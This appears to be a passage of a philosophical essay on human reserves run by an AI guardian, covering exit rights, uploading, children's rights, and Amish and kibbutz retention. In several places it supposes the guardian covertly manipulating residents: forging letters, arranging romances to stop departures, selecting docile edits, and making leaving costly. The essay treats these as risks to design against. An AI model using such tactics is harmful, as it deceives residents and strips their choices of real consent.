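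Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes a thought experiment by Michael Otsuka that challenges Okin's side. He imagines an enormous archipelago with more societies than anyone could need. If people there could easily leave an oppressive society but chose to stay, outsiders might have to accept that society as legitimate out of respect for their choice. A universe with billions of spare planets might offer such options, though no real country does.

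### When staying counts as consent

How much a resident's staying proves depends on what she believes about life outside and what she would lose by moving. Suppose she rates life in the reserve at 60 on some scale, believes life outside would be worth 80, and would lose 10 by moving. She will leave, because 80 − 10 is more than 60. If *B* is what she believes life outside is worth and *C* is what she would lose by moving, she stays only if life inside is worth at least *B* − *C* to her, which here is 70.

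A guardian could lower that threshold without improving life inside. If it convinced her that the outside was worth only 50, she would stay until life inside fell below 40. If it then made moving harder, so that the move took 30 off that value, she would stay until life inside fell below 20. Her decision to stay would then show only that the reserve was worth at least 20 to her, and if nobody outside would take her, it would show nothing about how good the reserve was.

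A real right of exit therefore has four conditions. Residents need to know about the outside, and they need to be able to judge what they learn, since otherwise *B* is wrong. They also need to be able to bear *C* and to have somewhere to go.

**Knowledge.** The guardian would probably control every message across the boundary. It could hold back the aunt's letters or write false ones in her style, and her family might never find out. Residents could get around this by sending some of their own people outside to report back, but the guardian would have to readmit them. In Alexander's scheme on Slate Star Codex, UniGov lets each community decide how much contact it wants with the others but requires every child to take a class about them, a conflict he does not fully resolve. A reserve that wanted both isolation and a real right of exit would have to make a similar exception.

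**Judgement.** Baccarini and Perhat's *Living According to Conscience* argues that people need the capacity to evaluate their own condition as well as freedom from force. Education can supply some of this capacity, but a well-educated uncle still couldn't know what it is like to be an upload. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul compares such choices to becoming a vampire. All your vampire friends recommend it, but that may be because becoming vampires changed their tastes. The aunt's enthusiasm for digital life may likewise be a result of uploading, which weakens it as evidence.

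In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished the losses a group may let a leaver suffer from those it has no right to impose. Former friends may stop visiting someone who has left their church, but an employer in that church should not dismiss them for leaving. By this standard, the guardian should not charge leavers for transport or punish their relatives. It is harder to say whether it must let them take their property, because land cannot be moved.

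Even with a free ticket, people who leave still face the greatest loss, that of their ties to family and community. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman, who writes that she could break with the old traditions if it were not for her love for her parents. Fagan describes a harsher case from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu women in the Netherlands. They have the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch women, but a wife who leaves a violent husband may lose her family, her community and much of her sense of who she is. A guardian cannot make up for such losses, but it can reduce them by letting emigrants write, call and, if it is safe, visit.

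Fagan asks what people are supposed to exit into. The father, who wants no alteration, would need air, food and gravity, which digital minds have no reason to provide. Leaving would be useless to him unless the founders had arranged a habitat outside, and the guardian could not guarantee his safety there unless its neighbours had agreed to it. Moravec predicts that emigrants will be eaten.

The best destination for him might be a second human reserve with different rules and a different guardian. This would satisfy Kukathas's demand for dispersed power better than any arrangement within one reserve could. The LessWrong post *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star* predicts that if everyone may leave and start again, communities will split at every quarrel until each has one or two people in it. That risk looks smaller for reserves, because they are expensive to found and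 most people stay where they are. Alexander points out that Canada is near, rich and English-speaking, yet hardly any of the Americans who prefer its policies move there.

### Enhancing without moving

Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander were writing about people who move, so their arguments support the father's freedom to leave the reserve much more directly than the mother's freedom to stay at home and get a stronger implant.

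The mother's case rests on morphological freedom. Anders Sandberg's 2001 paper, the standard defence of the idea, describes it as an extension of a person's right to their own body. If people may live and pursue happiness as they see fit, they need control over their bodies. Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, describes it as the right to be as one wishes as long as others can do the same. Transhumanists add the freedom to be whoever one wants to Nozick's freedom to do what one wants.

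Sandberg's right also protects people who refuse enhancement. Under it, nobody may force a deaf person to get an implant or the father to edit his genes. The founders of a reserve could agree and still think that the right to refuse is worth little when everyone else has accepted. If half the reserve had memory implants, the father might lose his job to someone who never forgot anything. No one would have forced him to get an implant, but he would face the competition that the reserve exists to prevent.

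Fuller gives another reason to separate the two groups. John Locke based political equality on the observation that people have different strengths but are about equally powerful and vulnerable, so they need each other. Enhancement could end this mutual dependence. Someone who could not fall ill and could outthink everyone else in town would have much less reason to keep a bargain with their neighbours.

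People may also want to live among others like themselves. The IEA, a British free-market think tank, published a defence of restrictive associations (IEA 2021) that uses the example of a minority-language group selling houses only to speakers of its language. The members can live together as they want only by excluding others. This limits outsiders' freedom somewhat, but forcing the members to accept outsiders would limit the members' freedom too.

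Under Kukathas's principle, the mother and her neighbours may dissociate from each other, but the principle does not settle who has to move. Founders who signed a charter might owe it to each other to leave if they broke its terms. The mother cannot make that promise for her daughter, and a contract between other people is not a good enough reason to require someone who never signed it to leave.

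A guardian could require the mother to move if her implant could take over the neighbours' machines, but it would have a much weaker case if the implant only helped her remember birthdays. Kukathas would say that she is free to enhance herself because she could accept the losses and leave. Okin's argument suggests that she is hardly free if enhancing herself means losing her home and family. Founders who want residents to have real control over their own bodies would therefore need to let them make small changes without leaving.

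### Whether an upload survives

The uncle's request is harder because no one knows whether he would survive uploading. A guardian risks confining him if it refuses and letting him die if it agrees.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to continue. Eric Olson holds that each of us is a human animal, which dies when its body does. Others follow Locke and look to memory and character, which could in principle continue in a machine. Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and nobody else continues you as closely. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought people care too much about identity, and that what matters is whether their mental life goes on. Richard Swinburne thinks a person has a soul, which no scan could detect.

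| Theory | A scan destroys the uncle's brain | A scan leaves him alive | What he has to consent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human animal (Olson) | He dies | He stays; a new person begins outside | His death, if the scan destroys his brain |
| Memory and character | He leaves | Two people have a claim to be him | Moving, with no way back to his old body |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | He leaves, if the upload is close enough | He stays, because the living man is the closer match | Moving, or the creation of someone else |
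| Mental life (Parfit) | What matters goes on | What matters goes on in both | Whatever he thinks matters about his future |
| Soul (Swinburne) | Nobody can tell from the outside | He presumably stays | A risk that nobody can measure |

The guardian could ask him whether he would still want the procedure if Olson were right, so it would not have to choose a theory before answering him. A dying man might say yes because he would like someone with his memories to carry on his work, and he would then have consented to the worst case.

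If he says no, he is staking his life on a theory. Courts in several countries already let competent adults do this. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die for a belief that the doctors do not share. The comparison is imperfect because the Witness asks doctors to withhold a treatment, while the uncle needs someone to scan his brain. His request is therefore closer to assisted dying, which fewer countries allow. The guardian could avoid taking part by letting him walk out of the reserve and upload elsewhere. But if the founders allow people to leave only this way, they need to be sure that someone outside will perform the scan.

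On Olson's theory, the uncle's consent also doesn't cover the upload, because the upload is a different person. If the uncle agrees to work for ten years to pay for the procedure, the upload would wake up owing a debt that someone else took on. It should therefore be able to reject any bargain he made, including a promise never to come back.

### Waiting, training and regret

A waiting period protects people who are depressed, or who have quarrelled with their families and will feel differently next month. Canada requires at least ninety days of assessment before an assisted death for anyone not already close to dying. The case for waiting is stronger if uploading might be fatal than if it is only a move. But if the uncle had eight weeks to live, he would die during a ninety-day wait and lose a possible escape, so the guardian would need an exception for him.

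The society he applied to join might also vanish during the ninety-day wait, which would be almost 250 years for digital minds running a thousand times faster than humans.

*Uploading Brain into Computer*, by Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), considers how to choose the first human upload. They want volunteers to give informed consent and complete a training period, as early American astronauts did in a one-year programme with about 570 hours of classes. The training would mainly give volunteers time to think about what they were doing and withdraw. They would also bar researchers and their relatives from volunteering, because such people might feel pressure to agree.

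Some of their rules would work badly as rules for who may leave. They propose an age range of 21 to 65, with the upper limit taken from the one for airline pilots. That range makes sense for choosing one healthy pioneer, but it would prevent old people from leaving, and they have the most to gain from a new body.

Feygin and colleagues also worry that a volunteer might regret the upload and be unable to switch it off. People who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project had a milder version of this problem, because they could not withdraw their data once it was public. Unlike DNA data, an upload can object to being withdrawn. If the uncle survived the scan and changed his mind, ending the upload to satisfy him would mean killing someone who remembered being him and wanted to live.

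### Why copying leaves someone inside

Non-destructive copying seems to avoid the risk. The guardian could let technicians scan the uncle while he slept and start the copy outside, as in KH's variant where each person branches into two. Even if the copy is not the uncle, he is still alive.

But when the uncle wakes up, he is still in the reserve. He and the upload both remember wanting to leave, but only the upload is outside. If he asks for more scans, each one will produce another emigrant, but he will still be inside and still want to leave.

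Before the scan, a resident might have thought he had an even chance of waking up outside, but that is no help to the man who wakes up inside. Parfit would tell him that the upload's life is about as good as his own survival. That might comfort him if he were dying, but it would comfort him less if he had forty more years to spend in a place he wanted to leave.

The technicians could destroy his brain before he woke. On Nozick's theory this would let him leave, because the living man would no longer be the closer match. Keeping his brain intact guards against a possible death, but it also prevents him from leaving. If the technicians waited until he had woken and eaten breakfast, they would be killing a man who had experiences that the upload did not share. Altering him so that he no longer wanted to go, as Moravec suggested for the copy left behind, would not help either. He would be content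 because someone else had changed his mind, but he would still be inside.

Copying may still be worth offering, since a resident might want a version of themselves to explore the galaxy while they stayed with their children. But a guardian that offered only copying would not give the uncle a right of exit. He would also need a way to leave in his own body, or a procedure that left no original behind, such as gradually replacing his neurons. With gradual replacement, he would cross the membership limit partway through and might have to finish outside the reserve.

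### Persuasion from both sides

All of this assumes that the uncle's wish to go is his own. If minds outside the reserve could talk any resident into leaving, and the guardian could talk any of them into staying, as might be the case, the uncle's choice would depend on who had spoken to him last.

Two experiments found that current AI models can persuade people, but neither suggests that an AI can convince anyone of anything. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Their confidence in the theories fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the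 models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the models in both experiments had only short conversations with strangers, while a guardian would be far more capable and would know each resident from birth.

Kukathas holds that if one person restricts another who does not mind, nobody else has grounds to step in. This principle gives the wrong result here, because a guardian that could make residents not mind could then do anything to them without giving anyone else grounds to step in.

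Alexander takes the influence of surroundings more seriously. His essay begins with cigarette billboards, which lead more people to smoke without forcing anyone to, and with colleagues who leave open boxes of doughnuts where he can't resist them. Because of such influences, UniGov stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to hear them. KH similarly fears that even a harmless AI could disrupt how people think just by being present. But blocking outside messages would leave the guardian as the only one able to persuade the people inside.

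Founders could instead forbid both sides from arguing. A resident who wanted to leave would tell the guardian, repeat the request after a fixed wait, and then go. During the wait, the guardian could answer factual questions but could not raise the subject. Unenhanced humans who had been outside could speak freely. KH's rule is to ask people what they would have wanted before AI. That could help the first settlers, but people born later would have no life before AI to refer to.

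A ban on arguments would still leave the guardian less obvious ways to influence the uncle. It could arrange for him to fall in love the week before his departure. He would probably never suspect it, and he might be happier as a result. Since no resident could catch the guardian doing this, the founders would have to build one that did not want to influence him.

The length of the wait should depend on how easily a resident could undo the choice. Someone who walks out and regrets it could return if the rules allowed, so a few days might be enough. A destructive scan cannot be undone, which justifies months of delay for a healthy person. Staying is less safe than it looks, because although a resident can always apply again next year, the guardian will have had another year to influence them.

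## Children born inside the reserve

The founders of a reserve can all consent to its rules, but their children cannot, and in time only people born inside will be left. If the reserve's legitimacy comes from their freedom to leave, they must reach adulthood able to leave. Whether they can may depend on what adults do or fail to do for them as children.

Choices about a child can follow one of three simple rules: the parents decide, the guardian decides, or the decision waits until the child is an adult. Waiting looks like the neutral choice, and a well-known philosophical argument supports it.

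### The right to an open future

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", Joel Feinberg discussed rights that adults have but small children cannot yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. He thought that others must save these rights for the child, and that someone can violate them before the child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a public pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later.

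*The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum 2014) shows that Feinberg wavers over how much this right protects. Feinberg sometimes wants children to grow up with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", but elsewhere he asks only that "certain key options" stay open.

Millum argues that the first version is absurd. Free speech includes the freedom to publish a newspaper, so parents or the state would have to give every eighteen-year-old the means to publish one. Even if parents only had to avoid closing options, a father who turned down a free baptism for his baby would violate her rights if the church accepted only people baptised as infants. The second version is more plausible, but Feinberg gives no way to tell which options are key.

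Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every future open, because time spent on one way of life can't be spent on another. She also thought that people can understand some ways of life only by immersing themselves in them, so a child who samples everything would miss those. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, concluded that a child's right to an open future is redundant, because whatever is sound in it follows from the child's interests or from other rights that nobody disputes.

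Altman (2019), in *Taking Precautions When Shaping a Child's Values*, accepts that every upbringing closes off some options and treats the problem as one of risk. Altman says parents should ask how likely their child is to want each kind of life, and how badly off the child would be without preparation for it. A young pianist who drops maths and science after two years of high school can catch up if they later want to be a scientist, but a boy who reaches adulthood with the secular education of a small child may never catch up. Altman thinks parents should guard against losses as serious as the boy's but may take smaller risks.

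These critics weaken the case for keeping *every* option open, but a reserve still has to keep open the option to leave. If its founders justify it by saying that anyone may leave, each child has to grow up able to do so. This requirement follows from the founders' own argument, so it holds even if Feinberg was wrong.

### Amish teenagers and high school

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are Christian communities that live apart from modern society. Their young people choose in late adolescence whether to be baptized and accept the church's rules. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers from Amish churches kept Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, at home after the eighth grade. A county court fined each father five dollars.

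The fathers accepted the first eight years of school, which taught children enough to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success, and took teenagers away from the community at the age when they should be learning to farm and preparing for baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the community as it then existed.

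The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish teenagers got at home. Wisconsin argued that those who later left the church would be unprepared for life outside. Burger called this highly speculative, since people with farm skills and good work habits should be able to find jobs. He also thought that if a state could "save" children from their parents by requiring more schooling, it would do much to decide their religion.

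Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because the majority had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one. Frieda had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed with the ruling on her father. Nobody had asked Barbara or Vernon for their views, so he wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear them before excusing their fathers. The majority answered that no one had claimed the children disagreed with their parents, and left open what should happen if one did.

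Burger's reasoning depends on facts that a reserve would lack, which weakens the ruling as support for founders who might cite it to leave education to parents. Amish farm skills were in demand both inside and outside the community. Outside a human reserve, digital minds would do almost any job for less, and a young person with excellent work habits might still be unable to find paid work. The dispute was also over two years of school at most. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, wrote that the case would have been very different for him if the Amish had refused all schooling. A reserve that taught its children nothing about the outside would be closer to that hypothetical case than to the real one.

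### A child who asks to leave

Suppose a child of two unenhanced parents asks to leave the reserve and the parents refuse. If the child is 18, the exit rules for adults apply, but if the child is 12 or 16, someone has to judge whether the child's wish should prevail.

Walter Polovchak was 12 when his parents, Soviet citizens who had moved to Chicago in January 1980, decided to go home. He and his 17-year-old sister ran away to a cousin's. The US government granted him asylum without telling his parents that he had applied, and later barred him from leaving the country. His parents sued and returned to the Soviet Union without him.

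In *Polovchak v. Meese* (1985), the Seventh Circuit found that the government had violated the parents' right to a hearing, but the judges refused to ignore Walter's wishes. They thought a 12-year-old was near the bottom of the age range in which a minor's choice might outweigh the parents', and a 17-year-old near the top. By then Walter was a few weeks from turning 18. He stayed in America, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Political asylum for Soviet youth masks legal gains for parental rights* reported that the case would make it harder for officials to bypass parents again.

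Waiting until a child reaches adulthood favours whoever has the child in the meantime. Walter probably benefited as much from the delay as from the judges, because he spent the five years of litigation in the country he had chosen. A child in a reserve would have to wait inside it, living with parents who wanted them to stay, under a guardian that might want the same.

A child can also be too young for any of this. In 2000 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the US government's refusal to consider asylum applications for six-year-old Elián González, whose father in Cuba wanted him back.

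The right age also depends on whether the child can undo the choice. The U.S. State Department presumes that children under 16 are too immature to give up their citizenship, and applies extra safeguards to 16- and 17-year-olds. A guardian could use similar ages for permanent departures and lower ones for temporary departures. The Seventh Circuit worried, among other things, that if Walter's parents took him back, he might not be able to return as an adult. A 12-year-old who spent a year in a human settlement outside, with a guaranteed way home, would risk much less. At 16, the child might leave for good after a hearing. Uploading could wait until 18, but the guardian would need its neighbours to agree not to upload visiting children, since it could not enforce an age limit outside the reserve.

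A rule that let parents decide would trap the children with the most urgent reasons to leave, such as those with violent parents. The guardian could do better by interviewing every child in private and hearing the parents too. Douglas argued that consulting Wisconsin's Amish schoolchildren was practical because a survey had counted only 256 of them. The guardian could consult the children even if there were millions of them.

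The guardian would have a conflict of interest, however. Feinberg's idea resembles a legal trust, in which a trustee looks after property until a child is old enough to have it. Pike (2020) objects in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights* that with children it is unclear who sets up the trust, who picks the trustee and whom the trustee serves. In a reserve, the founders would have picked the guardian before the child was born and told it to preserve the community that the child wants to leave. A human trustee with such divided loyalties would normally have to step aside. Founders could reduce the problem by telling the guardian to approve a mature child's request to leave even if it thought the choice unwise.

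Parents may also take a child out of the reserve. Marie Elizabeth Elg was born in the United States to Swedish parents who had become American citizens. They took her to Sweden as a child and became Swedish again. In *Perkins v. Elg* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that she was still American because she had chosen to keep her citizenship and come back as an adult. Under a similar rule, a child whose parents emigrated from the reserve would keep a place there until old enough to accept or refuse it.

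### Enhancement before birth

If a reserve excludes edited people, parents who edit an embryo not only choose a feature of their child's body but also give up her right to live there. The US State Department does not let parents renounce citizenship for a child of any age. By the same reasoning, a child should not lose her place in the reserve because her parents edited her, even if they knew the rule. A guardian that wanted no edited residents would have to prevent the editing or penalise the parents.

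Letting the guardian approve each edit would protect children from reckless parents, but it would also give the guardian control over what the next generation is like. For example, it could approve only edits that make people calmer and less curious, and after a few generations hardly anyone would ask to leave.

Waiting for the child's consent works well when the delay does no harm. *Rethinking the "open future" argument against predictive genetic testing of children*, for example, describes how doctors have traditionally advised against testing children for a genetic disease if no treatment in childhood would reduce the harm. That consensus has weakened as evidence has grown that families cope well with the results. When early treatment does help, postponing the test can harm the child's health.

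Enhancements differ in the same way, since some might work at any age and others only on a developing brain. Cochlear implants illustrate the second kind, though they are a treatment rather than an enhancement. People born deaf usually learn to understand speech much better if they get the implant as toddlers than if they get it as adults. So a guardian that made deaf children wait until 18 would in effect deny most of them spoken language. But Altman points out that a child who gets the implant and goes to a hearing school may never feel fully at home among Deaf people.

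| Enhancement | If parents act early | If everyone waits until 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Works at any age, reversible | The adult can remove it | The adult can get it |
| Works at any age, permanent | The adult cannot remove it | The adult can get it |
| Works only early, reversible | The adult can remove it | The adult can never have it |
| Works only early, permanent | The adult cannot remove it | The adult can never have it |

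Waiting keeps more options open if the enhancement is permanent and works at any age. If it is reversible but works only early, acting early keeps more options open, though a cautious guardian would probably assume the opposite. An edit to an embryo is usually permanent and possible only early, so someone has to decide before the child exists, and neither agreeing nor refusing can be undone later.

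Altman's approach can still help. Suppose an enhancement would benefit an adult who wanted it by *G* and harm an adult who did not by *H*. If *p* is the chance that the child will grow up to want it, the expected benefit is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is positive when *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*). If *G* and *H* are equal, the parents should go ahead when the child is more likely than not to want it.

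Suppose the guardian expels edited people, and expulsion harms the child by *X* whether or not she wants the edit. Then *p* has to exceed (*H* + *X*) ÷ (*G* + *H*). If *X* is 5, that is 75 per cent. If *X* is 10, even a child who was certain to want the enhancement would get no net benefit. The guardian could then correctly say that editing was bad for children, but only because of the guardian's own penalty.

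The value of *p* is hard to estimate because the edit may change it. A woman with an enhanced memory will probably be glad of it, and her sister may be just as glad to be unedited. Each would approve of what her parents did, so asking them as adults would not show which choice was better.

Parents could also get some of the same results by selecting embryos instead of editing them. If they made twenty embryos and chose the one with the most promising genes, their child would pass a test for edits alone. It is also hard to argue that the choice closed any of her options, because she would never have existed if they had chosen a different embryo. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, notes that philosophers are far from agreeing on how genetic selection or engineering might threaten an open future. Founders who banned editing to protect children's choices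 would have to decide whether to ban selection too.

### A child who is already edited

The daughter in the hypothetical family has already been edited, so it is too late to prevent the edit or ask her permission. The remaining decision is whether she may live with her family.

If her parents decide, she will presumably stay, unless they want to leave with her. If the guardian decides, it could follow the reasoning in a West Virginia case that Canopy Forum's *Yoders Rumspringa* (2026) describes. An Old Order Amish couple had fostered and then adopted three sisters, and in 2023 they took in the girls' newborn brother. The boy's court-appointed representative wanted him moved, arguing that an Amish upbringing would deprive him of education, health care and technology. The courts left him with the couple because they were the only family he had ever known and he could grow up with his sisters.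 The state's highest court agreed unanimously in November 2025.

The daughter has an even better claim to stay, since nobody says her home is bad for her. The case against her staying is about other people's interests, and a guardian acting for the whole reserve might give those more weight than a family court would. The West Virginia boy had a representative separate from the judge, though that representative lost. Founders could give the daughter a human advocate who could not overrule the guardian.

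Waiting would be the cruellest of the three rules for her. If she could stay until the guardian tested her at 18 to see whether her edit had made her too capable, she would grow up knowing that good marks might make her lose her home, and she would have good reason to fail exams on purpose. Nor could she undo the edit at 18. Elg, by contrast, only had to decide whether she wanted to stay American, without an official testing whether she was still American enough.

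Founders could give the daughter the same position by making her a full member from birth, with an ordinary right to leave as she grows up. If her edit turned out to be dangerous, the guardian could restrict its dangerous uses, as governments restrict what people may do with cars.

### Lessons about the outside

Children born in a reserve cannot ask to move to a place they have never heard of. Tegmark's benevolent dictator tells all children that they may move, but children in a reserve would need more than that. They would need to know how people live outside and what has happened to those who left, including any who died or regretted it. Before uploading, they would need to understand why philosophers disagree about whether a person survives it. They would also need skills that someone outside would pay for, or a reliable promise of support.

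The group Out for Change sued the Israeli government for allowing schools that leave children without such skills. According to Altman, the group's chair estimates that about half of ultra-Orthodox boys attend schools that teach no science or English, and teach maths only to the level of third graders in secular schools. Those who leave their communities struggle to find work.

Parents may object that lessons about the outside will draw children away. Altman tests this with an invented religious community in which 85 per cent of children stay religious without a secular education, but only 50 per cent do with one. Religious adults who had a secular education struggle to find a spouse, and secular adults who did not have one struggle to find a job. Teaching the children therefore puts 50 per cent of them at risk of never marrying, while not teaching them puts 15 per cent at risk of never working.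 Altman thinks most people would withhold the lessons in this case. They would be right unless never working was more than 3.3 times as bad as never marrying (0.50 ÷ 0.15).

Altman proposes teaching everyone. If every young adult has had the same lessons, no one is a worse match because of them, and the harm to those who stay disappears. A guardian could easily arrange this. But half the children would still leave, compared with only 15 per cent without the lessons.

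Altman does not count this as a harm to the children who leave, because they do not see their new lives as a misfortune. But their parents lose a great deal, and a small community might not survive. The political theorist William Galston defended such parents by arguing that liberal freedom includes a "right to live unexamined as well as examined lives", and that parents may have to shield their children from scepticism to protect that right. Nomi Stolzenberg described a different fear, that children who had to consider rival beliefs would end up ashamed of their parents' heritage and still half attached to it.

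American law has moved towards these parents. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Maryland parents who wanted to excuse their children from lessons that used LGBTQ-inclusive storybooks (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*). A lower court had thought that *Yoder* protected only the Amish, but according to Canopy Forum, the justices applied it to other religious parents and to individual parts of a curriculum.

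A similar opt-out in a reserve would do more harm. A child in a closed territory might have no other way to learn about gay people, whereas a Maryland child who misses a storybook will still meet them and read about them elsewhere. The parents who withdrew their children from the lessons would also tend to be those most opposed to their children leaving the reserve. Galston's argument is also weaker in a reserve, because a reserve that relies on exit needs residents who know of somewhere else to go. Parents could reasonably ask for a say in how the guardian taught the subject, and for time to make their own case.

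The timing of the lessons would affect what children wanted. Altman cites experiments in which people found an unavailable option more attractive if something drew their attention to the restriction, or if the restriction was not absolute. Telling 12-year-olds about a life they are not allowed to have until they are 18 would meet both conditions. Saying nothing would also influence them, because another study found that people think better of their own country when they believe it is hard to emigrate. Early visits might avoid both effects, since a child who had spent a month outside would know what was ordinary or disappointing about it.

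## How many stay when leaving is allowed

Even if every child in a reserve grew up knowing about the outside and able to live there, the founders could not predict how many would leave. Some evidence comes from communities that raise children apart from the surrounding society and let them leave as adults. The Amish and the Israeli kibbutzim are among the best documented.

### Amish families

About 85 per cent of people raised Amish stay. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) reports that 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church as young adults. The demographer Cory Anderson gave a similar figure, about 85 per cent, in an interview with Penn State. Anderson works with records of more than 263,000 people, roughly nine-tenths of the Amish population.

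Fewer stayed in the past. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) studied the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, using its 1993 directory, in which parents report what has become of their grown children.

| Born | Adult children in the directory | Share who had left the Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 181 | 31% |
| 1938–1947 | 467 | 17% |
| 1948–1957 | 785 | 11% |
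| 1958–1967 | 1,036 | 5% |

These percentages combine men and women, who left at nearly the same rates. They may be slightly too high, because Greksa and Korbin counted some people of unknown status as having left, a few of whom may have been living in other Amish settlements. The youngest group was only 25 to 35 years old in 1993, so some of its members may have left later, though most people who leave do so as young adults.

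Over the same period the Amish saw more of the outside world. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of Geauga household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 per cent, while more men took jobs in factories and construction. Greksa and Korbin suggest that this contact may have helped young people compare the two ways of life, and that most preferred their own. Hickey (2011), in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, instead argues that people with an eighth-grade education became less able to manage outside because work there came to need more schooling.

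The two explanations have opposite implications for consent. Young people stayed because they knew more about the alternative, if Greksa and Korbin are right, or partly because leaving had become harder, if Hickey is right. The directory records who stayed but not why, so it cannot settle this. Hickey points out that there is no group of Amish with a high-school education for comparison. Founders whose reserve kept 95 per cent of its children would be equally unsure why the children stayed.

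Strict Amish groups keep more of their children than lenient ones. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent, the Old Order 86 per cent and the more liberal New Order 60 per cent, according to figures Hickey takes from Charles Hurst and David McConnell's book *An Amish Paradox*. A later book, *The Amish*, found a similar spread. According to Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, fewer than 6 per cent left the more traditional groups and about half left the most progressive.

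Hickey thinks children in the strict groups are less prepared for life outside, and their elders teach them that they will go to hell if they don't come back and join the church. Donald Kraybill, a co-author of *The Amish*, adds that progressive families already live much like related churches that allow cars, so their children would have less to adjust to if they switched. Retention therefore depends partly on the alternatives nearby. If a second human reserve with looser rules opened near the first, the first might lose many people who would never have considered uploading. Its founders could see that as a failure, although it would mean that people were able to leave.

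The Amish also make leaving easier at one age and harder afterwards. A teenager who never joins the church may see less of the family but isn't shunned, while an adult who joins and then leaves can lose contact with them altogether. Hickey contrasts this with American Quakers in the nineteenth century, who made children members at birth and expelled those who broke the rules, but often stayed close to the people they expelled. Many young Quakers left. A reserve could copy the Amish timing and probably keep more people, but leaving would be harder for anyone who changed their mind at forty.

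Leaving also runs in families. In Geauga, at least one younger sibling left in 60 per cent of families where the first child had left, compared with 15 per cent where the first child had stayed. An older sibling who leaves can show younger ones what life outside is like, or they may all have been reacting to the same home. If example matters, the aunt's upload in the invented family makes the uncle's more likely, and his could influence his niece. A reserve might then keep nearly everyone for decades and lose people quickly once the first few to leave had done well.

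### Who left the kibbutz

A kibbutz is a voluntary Israeli community whose members traditionally owned everything in common and shared their income equally. They could leave whenever they liked, but without any share of the property. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) found that more than 20 per cent of members left between 1983 and 1995, when all kibbutzim still shared equally.

To find out who left kibbutzim, Abramitzky used a 4 per cent sample of Israelis whose 1983 and 1995 census answers had been linked by the statistics bureau. Members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than those with less. People in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled jobs over 9 points less likely. In the city, the leavers earned more than otherwise similar people who had grown up there. The few who moved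 from the city to a kibbutz had earned less than comparable people who stayed, even though kibbutzim screened applicants to avoid this.

Abramitzky explains the pattern with a simple model. Suppose half the members could earn 20 outside and the other half 10. If they share equally, everyone gets 15, and the high earners gain 5 by leaving. Now suppose the kibbutz also owns farms and factories that bring in 5 per member. Everyone gets 20, and the high earners have no reason to go. If that extra income falls to 2, an equal share is only 17, and the high earners gain 3 by leaving. The kibbutz can keep them only by giving up equal sharing and paying them 20, which leaves 14 for each of the others.

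In the late 1980s, the Israeli government's campaign against inflation left some kibbutzim with heavy debts, depending largely on when they had borrowed, and new regulations stopped richer kibbutzim from supporting the rest. Because much of the difference in wealth was due to luck, Abramitzky could use the crisis to study how wealth affected departures and equality. While all kibbutzim still shared equally, the richer ones lost fewer members, and later they kept more of their equality. Among 184 kibbutzim, being one standard deviation wealthier raised the chance of full equal sharing from about 14 to 26 per cent. Strong socialist beliefs also helped preserve equality but had no clear effect on how many people left.

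*Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, cautions against generalising from 1983–1995 to a longer period. Those years were unusually bad, but they are still informative for a reserve, because the gap between life inside and outside might suddenly widen there too.

A reserve that lost people as the kibbutzim did would lose its most capable residents first. Hirschman worried that the people quickest to leave a declining institution ("exit") are often those who would have complained most effectively ("voice"). The remaining residents would be worse at spotting a guardian's mistakes and, if it listened at all, at persuading it to correct them.

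Members were free to leave a kibbutz, but they would lose the use of its shared property. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". A guardian could encourage people to stay in the same way, by spending the reserve's income on fine houses, parks and concert halls instead of giving residents money. Residents would live well, but those who left would start again with nothing. Moravec's severance pay has the opposite effect because it rewards people for leaving.

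### A far better offer

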